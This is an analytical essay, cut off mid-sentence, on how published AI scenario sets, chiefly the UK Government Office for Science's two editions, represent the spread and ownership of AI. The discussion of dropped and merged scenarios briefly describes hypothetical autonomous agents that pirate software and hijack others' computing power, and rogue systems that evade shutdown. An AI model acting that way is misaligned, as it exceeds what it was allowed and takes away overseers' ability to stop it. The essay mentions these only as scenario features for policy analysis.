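# How Published AI Scenario Sets Represent the Spread and Ownership of AI

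## Scenario sets and the ways they can represent who has AI

A scenario set presents two or more possible futures for readers to compare, either as separate descriptions published together or as one story with branches. Governments, think tanks and AI companies have all published such sets about artificial intelligence. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK Government Office for Science, describes five versions of the year 2030 for civil servants to plan against. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes two versions of the rivalry between the United States and China. Every set's authors have to decide how many actors will have advanced AI, who will own it and who may use it. Some state these choices explicitly, with a scale or a number, while others leave them implicit in a story where one company leads and don't consider what would change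 if five did.

### Scenarios, forecasts and missing policies

A forecast describes what its author thinks is likely, usually by extending past trends. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a method guide for officials also by the Government Office for Science, distinguishes forecasts from scenarios by what they hold fixed. A forecasting model can use high, medium and low values for economic growth, for example, but it holds constant how the whole system works, so it becomes less reliable the further ahead it projects. A scenario can change the system itself. This matters for ownership because extending the market share trends of today's AI companies will never produce a world in which a government has nationalised them.

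Scenario sets also tend to omit probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 set. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considered assigning them but decided against it, preferring that policymakers think through each possibility. The 2026 UK set nevertheless lists findings that recur across most of its futures, including that the market for the most capable ("frontier") AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". The Government Office for Science adds that these findings are not predictions, but that one is hard to read as anything else, and a reader who believes it will give less weight to any scenario in which that market becomes less concentrated.

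Officials mostly use scenarios to stress-test policies. In its toolkit, the Government Office for Science recommends listing policy options down the side of a table and scenarios across the top, then marking each cell as robust, in need of modification, or redundant. An option that works in every scenario can go ahead, one that works in some becomes a contingency plan, and one that works in none goes back for revision.

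This is why many sets leave out the policies of the government they serve. *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which the Government Office for Science wrote in 2023 and published in 2025, calls this approach "policy off". If a scenario already included a British programme to buy AI chips, nobody could use it to test whether Britain should buy them. The report itself calls it implausible that the UK government will do nothing before 2030, and it omits largely favourable futures because most of the experts consulted thought good outcomes would need policy. The rule applies only to the UK government, so the scenarios can still include American and Chinese decisions as conditions that Britain has to live with.

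Anthropic does the reverse, building its two scenarios around different US policy choices. In one, the United States tightens its export controls on chips and stops Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and the gap is a few months. A reader cannot use these scenarios to test the policy, because each already assumes the policy's effect. They are better read as an argument for the policy by a company with a commercial stake in the American lead, though it is useful that Anthropic states in months how much spread it thinks policy can prevent.

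### Four meanings of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of AI from its first developers to others. The word covers several different facts, and they need not move together.

One way to represent who has AI is to count the actors who can build a leading system. That number is small. The Government Office for Science names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The answer also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. The Centre for Future Generations treats these separately, asking whether any single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors and whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. If four American companies were level with each other and eighteen months ahead of every Chinese developer, the field would be crowded when counted by company but not when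 counted by country.

Access is a separate matter. It covers who may use a system, on what terms, at what price and how long after its first use. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to selected partners only. Anthropic says the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Other software makers faced no technical barrier to the same benefit, but Anthropic had not selected them.

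Open-weight models are models whose trained numerical values (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes them from open-source models, since developers often keep the training data and code private, and notes that the weights cannot be recalled once released. The developer therefore cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the model or raise the price, as it can with customers of a closed model. The time by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones thus shows roughly how long a capability stays under its first owner's control. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this lag is 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science put it at around three months, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The Office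 says that three months still matters in a race between developers but is almost nothing for society's uptake of AI. It also notes that a six-month lag is a smaller gap in capability when progress is slow than when it is fast.

Adoption is how widely and deeply people and organisations actually use AI. Use can also be wide without being deep. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, yet the Government Office for Science, drawing on British official statistics, reports that only around one firm in four uses AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it.

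Scenario sets differ on whether to treat adoption as a separate factor. The Centre for Future Generations dropped rapid uptake from its core list of factors, reasoning that the number of users follows from how capable the systems are, who develops them, how safe they are to release and how hard the developers compete. The Government Office for Science gives adoption its own scale. It generally assumes that more capable AI brings more adoption, but warns that very capable systems could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted, or if law and organisational habits stand in the way. Its approach seems better, because if that can happen, capability alone does not determine adoption.

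Suppose that only two companies can build leading AI systems, and both sell a good general assistant to anyone for the price of a newspaper. AI has then hardly spread at all if measured by the number of builders, but has spread about as far as it can if measured by access. If neither company publishes its weights and nobody else comes close, the open-weight lag is long, though adoption could be high or low. A school choosing a tutoring program can easily get AI, but a foreign government has to worry about being cut off by the companies' home country, so labeling this future either "concentrated" or "widely diffused" would mislead one of them.

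### Owning models, chips and profits

Ownership means which companies or states hold and control the models, the chips and the profits. A company that keeps its weights secret owns its model in a strong sense, though a state may be closely involved. The Government Office for Science describes the leading Chinese developers as effectively public-private partnerships, and treats it as uncertain whether other governments will partner with their AI companies or nationalise them. When the weights are public, no one has exclusive control of the model, and the chips matter more because running a downloaded model still requires them.

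Chips are hard to assign to an owner. Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, but it sells them to others. The company that holds the chips may not be the one using them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which US law does not reach because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. A compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing power that an actor owns or uses, so the figure for such a company depends on whether ownership or use is counted.

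Ownership of the best model is a poor guide to who has access to AI, who uses it, and who profits from it. A country might have cheap access and high adoption while most of the gains go to shareholders abroad. If good models are free and competition is fierce, the chipmaker may collect the profit, or customers may benefit through lower prices.

### Axis, background assumption, parameter

An encoding is the device by which a scenario set represents diffusion or ownership.

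An axis is a scale between two extreme outcomes, on which the authors place each scenario. For example, the first UK set gives each of its five futures a score from 1 to 5 for access. An axis is usually based on a critical uncertainty, a factor that the authors judge both important and hard to predict. In the Government Office for Science's toolkit, workshop participants sort the forces of change by importance and certainty, then choose their axes from the forces that are important but uncertain.

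A background assumption is a condition that is the same in every scenario or branch of a set. For example, an American company leads and a Chinese rival follows in both endings of *AI 2027*, a story that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. "Policy off" is a declared background assumption. Undeclared ones are harder to spot because comparing the scenarios doesn't reveal them.

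A parameter is a quantity whose stated value one can change to get another scenario. An example is Europe's share of the world's AI compute in the Arq Foundation's *Europe 2031* (2026), which is slightly more than 5% at the end of the main story and 15% in the alternative that the epilogue hints at. The foundation's *Compute Forecast* gives the reasoning behind both numbers.

Some sets combine axes with yes-or-no thresholds. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places the scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations on a chart with the speed of AI progress on one axis and the concentration of its development on the other. It acknowledges that neither axis is precisely defined, but the thresholds beneath them are: a lead of one year, or public weights for a model trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Once somebody has published the weights of such a model, the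 second threshold remains met permanently, whereas the lag between open and closed models can widen again.

### A test for contrasts that matter to a decision

A ministry that reads a scenario set wants to know whether the spread of AI, as opposed to everything else that varies between the futures, should change what it does. A set gives a decision-relevant contrast on diffusion if it meets four conditions:

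1. At least two of its scenarios differ in diffusion.
2. A reader can tell that difference apart from the other differences between them.
3. Some named choice ranks differently in the two scenarios.
4. A reader could observe which of the two is coming about.

If a scenario set treats who has AI as a background assumption, it can't show what difference that makes, because it is the same in every scenario. Even if it varies, its effect may be hard to isolate. If AI is both more capable and more concentrated in one scenario than in another, a policy that fails there may fail for either reason. When the two factors change together across the set, they are confounded, and no one can separate their effects. The Government Office for Science tells its workshop leaders to pick independent axes, and the Centre for Future Generations chose its core factors to be as causally independent as possible.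 But capability and concentration may be linked in reality. In its 2026 evidence, the Government Office for Science links higher capability to narrower access, because the likely route to very capable systems runs through a few large companies with vast amounts of data and compute. Scenarios that reflect this link will be plausible, but they will confound capability with concentration.

The condition on ranking needs two options, not one. Take a government that must choose between renting AI from a foreign company and building a data centre of its own. Write V(rent, open) for the value of renting in a future where leading systems are on sale to everyone, V(build, closed) for the value of building in a future where they are not, and so on. The condition holds if

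V(rent, open) > V(build, open) and V(build, closed) > V(rent, closed).

The closed future must change the choice between the two options, not just make both worse. An ordinary stress test can miss this, because a team may write "modify" in every cell under a gloomy scenario and learn only that the scenario is bad for every option. The Centre for Future Generations similarly counts a factor as decision-relevant if a change in it would alter strategic decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go. But without two named options to compare, a team can easily claim that a factor meets this criterion without showing that it does.

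The Government Office for Science asks its readers what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching. Analysts can estimate a compute share or a lag, with some error, but a position on an axis without units is much harder to estimate. The signs also have to appear early enough to act on. The Arq Foundation reckons that large data centres take several years to build, so most of the extra capacity from a European decision in 2026 would come online in 2030 or 2031. A government that waits until 2030 to see which future it is in would be too late to have that capacity by 2031. Because most sets include no probabilities, readers have little besides such signs to help them decide which of two rankings to act on.

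The main sets encode diffusion and ownership as follows.

| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon | Main encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2030 Scenarios* | Government Office for Science | April 2025 (written 2023) | 2030 | Axes, scored 1 to 5 |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | 2027, then two endings | Background assumption |
| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* | Centre for Future Generations | July 2025 | Up to 2032 | Axis, over yes-or-no thresholds |
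| *2028* | Anthropic | May 2026 | 2028 | Parameter: lead in months |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 2030 | Axes, scored 1 to 5 |
| *Europe 2031* | Arq Foundation | June 2026 | 2031, epilogue in 2034 | Parameter: compute share |

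## The UK government scenarios: access as one scored scale among several

The two British scenario sets are the clearest example of scoring futures along an axis, and access to AI is one of several axes they use. Civil servants can see from a chart which futures are open and which are closed. How useful the chart is to them depends on how the Government Office for Science set the scale and how many different facts it combined into one number.

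### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The Office put the first set together quickly in 2023 so that it would be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. It drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It used desk research and workshops to list 27 uncertainties about AI, then grouped them into five critical ones: capability, safety, the level and distribution of use, the geopolitical context, and "Ownership, access, and constraints". The last covered market structure, public access, closed versus open-source models, system design, investment, and the supply of data and computing power.

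For each of five critical uncertainties, the Government Office for Science then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For ownership, these were "controlled access", where big technology companies own most of the leading systems and customers reach them over the internet, and "open access", where start-ups and open-source developers matter more and people run AI on their own machines. The Office calls such pairs an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Even so, the five pairs can be combined into 2^5 = 32 possible futures.

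To cut the 32 down, the Office used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting factors that can't be expressed as equations. The analyst lists the factors and the possible states of each, then checks the states against each other in pairs, asking, for example, whether very capable AI can coexist with open access, or unsafe AI with heavy use. If two states can't coexist, the analyst discards every future that contains both. People can usually answer questions like these more easily than they can judge whether a whole imagined world is consistent.

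The five axes form ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 combinations to judge. Ruling out one combination on its own removes eight of the 32 futures, or a quarter, because the other three axes can still go either way. Four suitably chosen exclusions are enough to leave 13 futures, the number the Office was left with. Its method chapter gives the counts but not the rejected pairs, so a reader can't tell which judgements removed the other 19. The result is also hard to square with the Office's advice that axes should be independent of each other, since the test would have removed nothing if the five had been fully independent.

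Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose the final five. The Office wanted a set that was "sufficiently diverse and interesting", so the vote was about variety, and the fact that three of the five chosen had controlled access doesn't indicate how likely controlled access is. Finally, the Office wrote the narratives and put back the detail it had stripped out. Intermediate scores such as 2, 3 and 4 presumably date from this stage, because the pair test used only the extremes.

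For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science kept the framework but separated AI's effect on jobs from the use of AI, creating a sixth axis. Six axes would give 64 combinations of extremes, but the Office does not describe a new round of elimination and voting. It rewrote the scenarios around the updated axes and had experts test them in workshops and peer review. Four of the 2026 scenarios were developed from scenarios in the first edition, and one, Augmented Growth, is new.

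### The scores

In the first edition a 5 means more capable, more open, safer, more widely used or more cooperative.

| First edition (written 2023, published April 2025) | Access | Capability | Use | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
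| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The second edition renames several axes and adds labour displacement, where a 5 means that AI mostly replaces workers.

| Second edition (June 2026) | Distribution and model access | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | Security | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
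| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In the first edition, access is the only axis on which the Office placed every scenario at one end or the other of the five-point scale. The second edition uses four different values for distribution, so it can at least describe a world that is partly open.

The scores in the two tables are mostly not comparable. The Government Office for Science warns that 1 and 5 mark the ends of what is plausible by 2030, and that readers should interpret them relative to the current state of AI and the time left. In the 2026 edition, a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. The Office also rewrote the end points between editions. AI "Wild West", from the earlier edition, and Open Frontier,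 from the later one, both score 5 for access, but the first 5 means a shift towards start-ups and running AI locally, while the second means a frontier where many countries compete and open models are about as good as closed ones.

The Office doesn't entirely follow its own warning. In Annex C, which lists the changes since the first edition, it describes raising and lowering scores as if the scale had stayed the same. For example, the adoption score rises from 3 in AI Disrupts the Workforce to 5 in its successor, Transformation Economy. The Office sensibly explains that AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. This corrects the scenario's story, so the two-point difference doesn't measure how much more adoption the Office came to expect between 2023 and 2026.

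Annex C also disagrees with the rest of the document about Slow Burn. The narrative's heading scores distribution at 3, and the text description of the scenario's chart puts it at around 3, but in the annex the Government Office for Science reports changing the score from 1 to 2. The PDF has the same discrepancy between narrative and annex. The table above uses 3 because it better fits the story, in which the gap between open and closed models has narrowed, price competition has made AI widely affordable, and the American lead is thin. The annex may preserve a score from an earlier draft. A team comparing Slow Burn with Take-Off, which scores 2, would find the two futures equally open if it used the annex score for Slow Burn, but not if it used the narrative score.

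### How ownership dropped out of the axis

The Government Office for Science combined factors that can easily vary independently in the first edition's access axis. The controlled end had ownership by big technology companies, high investment per model, high computing requirements, and a constrained supply of data, chips and algorithms. The open end had the reverse of each. Some of these factors describe who has AI, while others are possible reasons why few people have it.

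In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, a companion paper from October 2023, two scenarios include developments that conflict with their access scores. Unpredictable Advanced AI scores 5, at the open end of the axis, which includes an unconstrained supply of chips. Yet its open world comes about partly because disruption to supply chains makes chips scarce and slows the big companies down. Meanwhile, open-source developers learn to combine smaller systems that need less data and computing power, helped by well-known researchers who leave the big companies because they fear the concentration of power. AI Disrupts the Workforce scores 1, at the closed end, and the technology giants do dominate, but a shortage of data centres pushes them towards narrower systems with lower computing requirements, which belong at the open end.

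In 2026 the Office moved constraints into the capability axis, reasoning that they correlate more directly with capability. This improved the access axis, which now comes closer to describing who has AI. But the separation is incomplete. Capital remains under distribution in the evidence annex, and scarce computing power still limits access in the narratives. In Augmented Growth it restricts who can use the most capable systems, and in Open Frontier it pushes businesses from proprietary models towards cheaper open-weight ones. The Office probably couldn't have avoided this, because a shortage of chips affects both how good AI gets and who can run it.

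The renaming matters more for ownership, because the opening question under this heading in the first edition was "Who controls systems?" The Government Office for Science now asks how concentrated frontier development will be across companies and nations, how long advantages will last, how accessible or expensive AI will be, and how open and closed systems will compare. At 1 on the scale, frontier development is "monopolised by a few companies and countries", closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs and contained releases keep the public from using the best systems. At 5, many companies and countries compete, open and closed models are similarly capable, and frontier systems are "affordable and accessible to all". Neither description refers to ownership, unless "monopolised" is read as implying it.

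The first edition treats part of the concentration question as a background assumption instead of scoring it on the access axis. Besides its critical uncertainties, it lists more certain developments, which readers may assume are present to some extent in all five scenarios. One is that a few AI companies will stay at or close to the frontier. The Government Office for Science reasons that even if open-source developers made an important advance, the leading companies would quickly catch up. The big companies would therefore still be at or near the frontier even in a very open future.

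The Office does give readers ways to challenge this assumption. One of its "wildcards", outcomes it considers possible but unlikely by 2030, is a security breach at the leading AI company that makes its models available to anyone with the skill and resources to run them. That would move a future some way along the access axis in a day. In the 2026 edition, one of the example shocks for policy teams is that somebody gets an edge on the big companies and they fail to catch up. Neither is a scored scenario, so a team that works through only the five narratives won't encounter them.

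### Four facts in one number

The 2026 score covers at least four things: competition among firms, concentration among countries, the gap between open and closed models, and price. The terms on which developers release their systems are arguably a fifth. The narratives are detailed enough to separate these things.

| Scenario | Score | Firms at the frontier | Countries | Open-weight models | Price and release |
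|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Large companies survive a market correction, many start-ups fail | Narrow US lead, with conditions favouring China | Gap has narrowed | Competition on price, widely affordable |
| Open Frontier | 5 | A competitive range of providers | US, Europe and China, with China setting standards in most regions | Gap has narrowed significantly | Affordable |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Several companies | US leads | Gap has partly narrowed | Limited access to the most capable systems, wide use of others |
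| Transformation Economy | 1 | Two companies | US firms hold nearly all the market | About 18 months behind | Affordable for most uses |
| Take-Off | 2 | One public-private partnership | US leads, China catching up | Further behind, and notable developers have stopped releasing them | Public waits about six months, prices relatively affordable |

The Office gives no rule for combining these into a score. Slow Burn and Augmented Growth both score 3. In Slow Burn the American lead is thin and suppliers compete on price, while in Augmented Growth American companies are ahead and there isn't enough computing power to give everyone the best systems. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether to look for a non-American supplier.

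Transformation Economy's access score is the hardest to reconcile with the scenario itself. Two American companies dominate the market and control much of the computing power and the routes to customers. Their rivals are racing to catch up, and some have collapsed or retreated into niches. Open-weight models trail by around 18 months, six times the lag that the Office reports for 2026. These conditions fit the bottom of the access scale, but the prices don't. AI has become so cheap to run that replacing a worker with it costs substantially less than hiring a person, and only certain uses, such as compute-heavy research, remain very expensive. Most people also rely on the two companies' leading systems, so they are hardly shut out.

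One could defend the score of 1 because the scale's end points mostly concern the frontier, where heavy users still pay a great deal. A competition regulator would find this future as closed as the score suggests. But a score based on the frontier is of little help to a hospital that wants an assistant for its doctors. The hospital might find this future about as accessible as Open Frontier, which scores four points higher.

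Access to models may be good value for each firm while the country as a whole sends a large sum overseas. In its economic assumptions for this scenario, the Office assumes that the cost of access partly offsets the gains of British businesses, as profits go to frontier companies abroad.

In Take-Off, the leading American companies have consolidated into a public-private partnership that controls access to the most advanced systems. The US government gets each new system first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. Public systems end up around six months behind the frontier.

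As described, Take-Off looks more closed than Transformation Economy by the Office's own end points, yet it scores a point higher for access. It has one leading organisation where the other scenario has two, notable developers no longer publish new weights, and contained releases keep the public from the best systems, as the description of a 1 requires. The Office doesn't explain the score. It may have given credit for China being close behind, or for the public eventually getting the systems. The annex of changes doesn't list the change in score, although the scenario's predecessor, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scored 1 for access.

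Staged release also means that no single access score can be right for everyone. In Take-Off, the British government would have some access to a new system months before British banks did, while a French ministry, outside the Five Eyes, would presumably get access only when the public did. The wait would be a bigger disadvantage than in Slow Burn because AI advances much faster in Take-Off.

### State control without a scale

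State ownership is separate from the number of suppliers. A single dominant AI company could be private or an arm of government, and ten companies could all answer to the same ministry. State control matters to foreign customers because a private monopolist will usually want to keep selling, whereas a government may cut off supply for reasons unrelated to money.

The Government Office for Science's 2026 narratives for Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe, in almost identical wording, the US government using a range of policy levers to steer the leading companies without having taken full ownership of them. One scenario scores 3 for distribution and the other scores 1, so the score doesn't track state control. In Take-Off, the American companies are in partnership with the state and China has fully nationalised its AI sector. The distribution paragraphs for Slow Burn and Open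 Frontier don't mention state control or ownership.

The chart alone therefore doesn't show what is probably the largest change of ownership in the set. Take-Off appears as a 2, slightly more open than the scenario with two private companies. The evidence annex doesn't help much either, because the Office discusses partnerships and nationalisation there under "Access and cost", next to paywalls and the price of AI.

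State control could also change after 2030 without any change in the number of suppliers. In its outlook to 2040 for Transformation Economy, the Office suggests that the United States could nationalise its leading AI companies and restrict access to their systems. In the Take-Off outlook, it raises the possibility that the United States stops releasing systems to the public or to allies. A British official might reasonably consider these the document's most important sentences about access, since they concern whether the UK can keep using AI it has come to depend on.

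The discussion of who owns profits and data centres is similarly scattered. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning constraints limit Britain's supply of computing power, so the country relies increasingly on cloud providers elsewhere in Europe and more profit goes abroad. This outflow, combined with job losses, causes much of the economic damage in the scenario. The Office describes it under adoption and labour displacement, so a team that looked up ownership under distribution would miss most of it.

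Adding a sixth or seventh axis for ownership would have made the scenarios harder to develop, because each new two-ended axis doubles the number of combinations and workshop participants have limited patience. But the Office accepted that difficulty for labour displacement, which it separated from adoption to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with what that use does to jobs. The same reasoning would support separating who owns AI from who can access it.

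### What goes with open access

In both editions, the Government Office for Science describes how it expects access to vary with other factors, including capability. In 2023, it reported that experts found open access most coherent with lower capability, since start-ups and open-source developers can catch up when progress is slow. They paired higher capability with controlled access, since few companies have the resources that the best systems need. In the 2026 edition, the Office repeats both links but weakens the first. It now writes that slower progress may let open models catch up, but that this is not guaranteed, and that the gap has narrowed even while progress was rapid. This narrowing counts against the link, because by the original reasoning rapid progress should have widened the gap.

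Both editions also associate openness with worse safety. Authorities find open systems harder to monitor, and users can retrain the systems to remove safeguards. The Office accepts that openness could also improve safety, because outsiders can inspect an open model for faults and test it more thoroughly. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the main danger is malicious use or an undetected flaw in a model that everyone relies on.

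The Office changed its view of how access relates to use. The experts in 2023 thought controlled access went with higher use, because big firms are generally better at getting many people to adopt a technology. In 2026 the Office links higher adoption with wider distribution, because capable and accessible open-weight models would let more people and firms use AI, but it adds that adoption could also be very high in a concentrated market of closed models. Both mechanisms are plausible. The Transformation Economy scenario follows the older one, with scores of 1 for distribution and 5 for adoption.

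The link between access and global cooperation is the weakest. In 2023 the argument was that countries find it difficult to cooperate on AI if they can't control who has it. The 2026 edition still pairs wider distribution with lower cooperation, but the accompanying explanation is that lower demands for computing power and data would let open-source developers compete nearer the frontier. That is a reason to expect more competitors, but it doesn't explain why governments would cooperate less.

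The Office treats these as tendencies, and its scenarios often go against them. AI Disappoints combines low capability with controlled access. AI Disrupts the Workforce and Transformation Economy both combine controlled access with the lowest possible score for cooperation. The biggest exception was Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for both capability and access. At the time, most of the experts the UK government consulted thought open-source models would not catch up with the leading companies. In 2026 the Office merged that scenario's themes of unsafe, unpredictable AI into Take-Off, which scores 2 for distribution, and the set no longer has a future in which the most capable AI is also widely available.

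## Which comparisons the UK scores allow, and how one department used them

The UK scenarios can show what difference access makes only if access varies while the other factors stay the same, or nearly the same. The score tables give a rough idea of how closely the scenarios meet this condition.

### How closely access follows the other scores

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of scores move together. It runs from −1 (one score falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise steadily together). The Government Office for Science doesn't calculate correlations for its scenarios, but readers can do so from the published scores. The results describe how the Office arranged its scenarios but aren't evidence of how AI will develop, because the five scenarios were picked by hand and aren't a sample of possible futures. The calculation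 also treats every one-point step as equal, though a step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as a step from 4 to 5.

In the first edition, the five access scores average 2.6 and the five safety scores average 3.2. For each scenario, subtracting the matching average from each score gives two differences, which are then multiplied.

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Access − 2.6 | Safety − 3.2 | Product |
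|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | −1.2 | −2.88 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 2.4 | −2.2 | −5.28 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −1.28 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | −1.6 | 1.8 | −2.88 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −1.28 |

The products add up to −13.6. The squares of the access differences add up to 19.2 and those of the safety differences to 10.8, so the coefficient is

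r = −13.6 / √(19.2 × 10.8) = −13.6 / 14.4 ≈ −0.94

This is close to the minimum. The two open scenarios score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three controlled ones score 4 or 5. The same calculation gives the other figures below. The last column uses the lower distribution score that the Office's annex gives for Slow Burn.

| Access or distribution compared with | First edition | Second edition | Second edition, Slow Burn at 2 |
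|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security | −0.94 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Capability | +0.22 | −0.64 | −0.47 |

Suppose a team used the first edition to test a rule that only the largest AI companies must have their systems checked for safety. The rule would probably do badly in both open futures, because many developers would fall outside it and because the systems are more dangerous. The Government Office for Science seems to have the first reason in mind when it suggests that regulation may have to cover anyone who develops or uses a powerful open model. But the team couldn't check whether that reason explains the result, because the set has no future that is open and safe, or closed and unsafe.

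The second edition mostly fixes this. Take-Off scores 2 for distribution and has the worst security score in the set, so a team can't blame its danger on openness. But distribution now tends to fall as capability rises. The discrepancy over Slow Burn changes the strength of that relation but not its direction.

### The missing future of capable AI in many hands

Most of the change comes from the loss of one scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for both capability and access in the first edition. In it, open-source developers release autonomous agents that can plan long tasks and learn new skills. The agents sometimes pirate software or hijack other people's computing power to reach their goals. The big companies catch up within a few weeks, but by then fast-moving users have made scientific breakthroughs and launched serious attacks, and the tools remain available to bad actors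 afterwards. Start-ups and highly skilled people use the tools heavily, while the public sector hardly uses them.

The Government Office for Science used this scenario to raise questions that don't come up in the same form when a few companies control the best systems. It asked who is accountable for harm done by a model that strangers have altered, and how authorities could track a system or shut it down after its release. It also asked where competitive advantage would come from if everyone had the best models, and suggested that it might go to whoever has the best data.

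In the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science merged this scenario into Take-Off because both covered misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its operators didn't intend. The merger is reasonable if misalignment is the subject, but the two scenarios differ in who has the AI. British officials can at least try to persuade Washington to restrain a misaligned system run by one American partnership, but they have no single operator to approach if thousands of people are running their own copies.

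As a result, every scenario above the lowest capability score now scores 3 or less for distribution. Open Frontier partly fills this gap. Although it scores only 1 for capability, its AI can write nearly all code and run cyber campaigns lasting weeks, and rogue systems sometimes evade shutdown. A team that mainly cares about cyberattacks may find this scenario challenging enough.

The set is less useful for questions about work and profits. In Open Frontier, AI still can't do most of what a remote worker does, whereas in Transformation Economy it can, but two American companies supply it and the profits go abroad. If British firms could download models that did the same work, job losses might be just as large while far less money left the country. That would give the Treasury a different problem, which no scenario in the set covers.

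The scenario was also arguably more plausible by the time the Office dropped it, since open-weight models had narrowed their lag behind closed ones to about three months. The Office doesn't give implausibility as a reason for the merger.

Adding a sixth scenario to the 2026 set, scored 5 for both distribution and capability, would weaken the correlation between the two from −0.64 to about −0.14. But if the new scenario kept the old scenario's safety score of 1, the correlation between distribution and security would strengthen from −0.18 to about −0.42. A future with capable, open and reasonably secure AI might be a more useful addition, if experts could make it believable.

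### Two pairs with equal capability

A team can also compare scenarios with the same capability score. The 2026 edition has two such pairs, and the capability descriptions within each pair are nearly identical. In the table, the more open scenario of each pair comes second.

| Axis | Slow Burn → Open Frontier | Transformation Economy → Augmented Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
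| Distribution and model access | 3 → 5 | 1 → 3 |
| Adoption | 1 → 3 | 5 → 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| Security | 4 → 2 | 4 → 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 → 2 | 1 → 5 |

Distribution rises by two points in both pairs, but every other axis moves in opposite directions. In the first pair, the more open future has more adoption, more job losses, worse security and less cooperation. In the second, it has less adoption, fewer job losses, better security and much more cooperation. Someone who read only one pair might conclude that open access threatens jobs or that it protects them, depending on the pair. The opposite movements also help explain why distribution and security are only weakly correlated across the whole set.

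Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have a market correction in 2028 and cuts to safety research, so these don't explain the gap in security. But progress slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science attributes the slowdown to a shortage of computing power, the limits of current AI designs and a lack of specialised data. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, which slows progress and pushes businesses towards open-weight models that need less computing power. A British team comparing the two would therefore be comparing a fairly peaceful world with one with conflict in East Asia.

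The second pair also differs in the supply of computing power. In Augmented Growth, electricity grids and data centres can't keep up with demand, so organisations ration their use of AI. In Transformation Economy, more energy, more chips and better algorithms have made AI cheap to run, although Britain's own supply is short. Earlier AI incidents have also led allies to agree on safety standards in Augmented Growth, but there is no comparable agreement in Transformation Economy.

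These differences probably explain the job losses better than distribution does. In both pairs, the scenario with more displacement is the one where organisations give AI more autonomy. Firms in Augmented Growth keep humans involved for legal and social reasons, and because there isn't enough computing power to automate everything. The number of companies selling AI has little to do with this. Open access may also have opposite effects at different levels of capability, but the set has only one pair at each level, which is too few to test this.

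In the first edition, one pair of scenarios has equal capability scores. Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge both score 5, and their access scores are at opposite ends of the scale. However, the scenario with controlled access also scores three points higher for safety and for use, and one point higher for cooperation. A team could still use the pair to ask what it would do if the most capable AI were in many hands instead of few, but it couldn't tell which of the differences had changed its answer.

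### What the health department did with the scenarios

In the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science describes only one department's use of the scenarios in any detail, that of the Department of Health and Social Care. The department wanted to stress-test its current strategies, find where they might fail and identify actions that would work in several futures. It adapted the Office's scenarios instead of writing new ones.

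First, it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption. Its reasoning was that advanced AI would exist in any case, so the strategic question was how the UK health and care system would deploy it, govern it and capture its value. It then gave four of the other factors new meanings:

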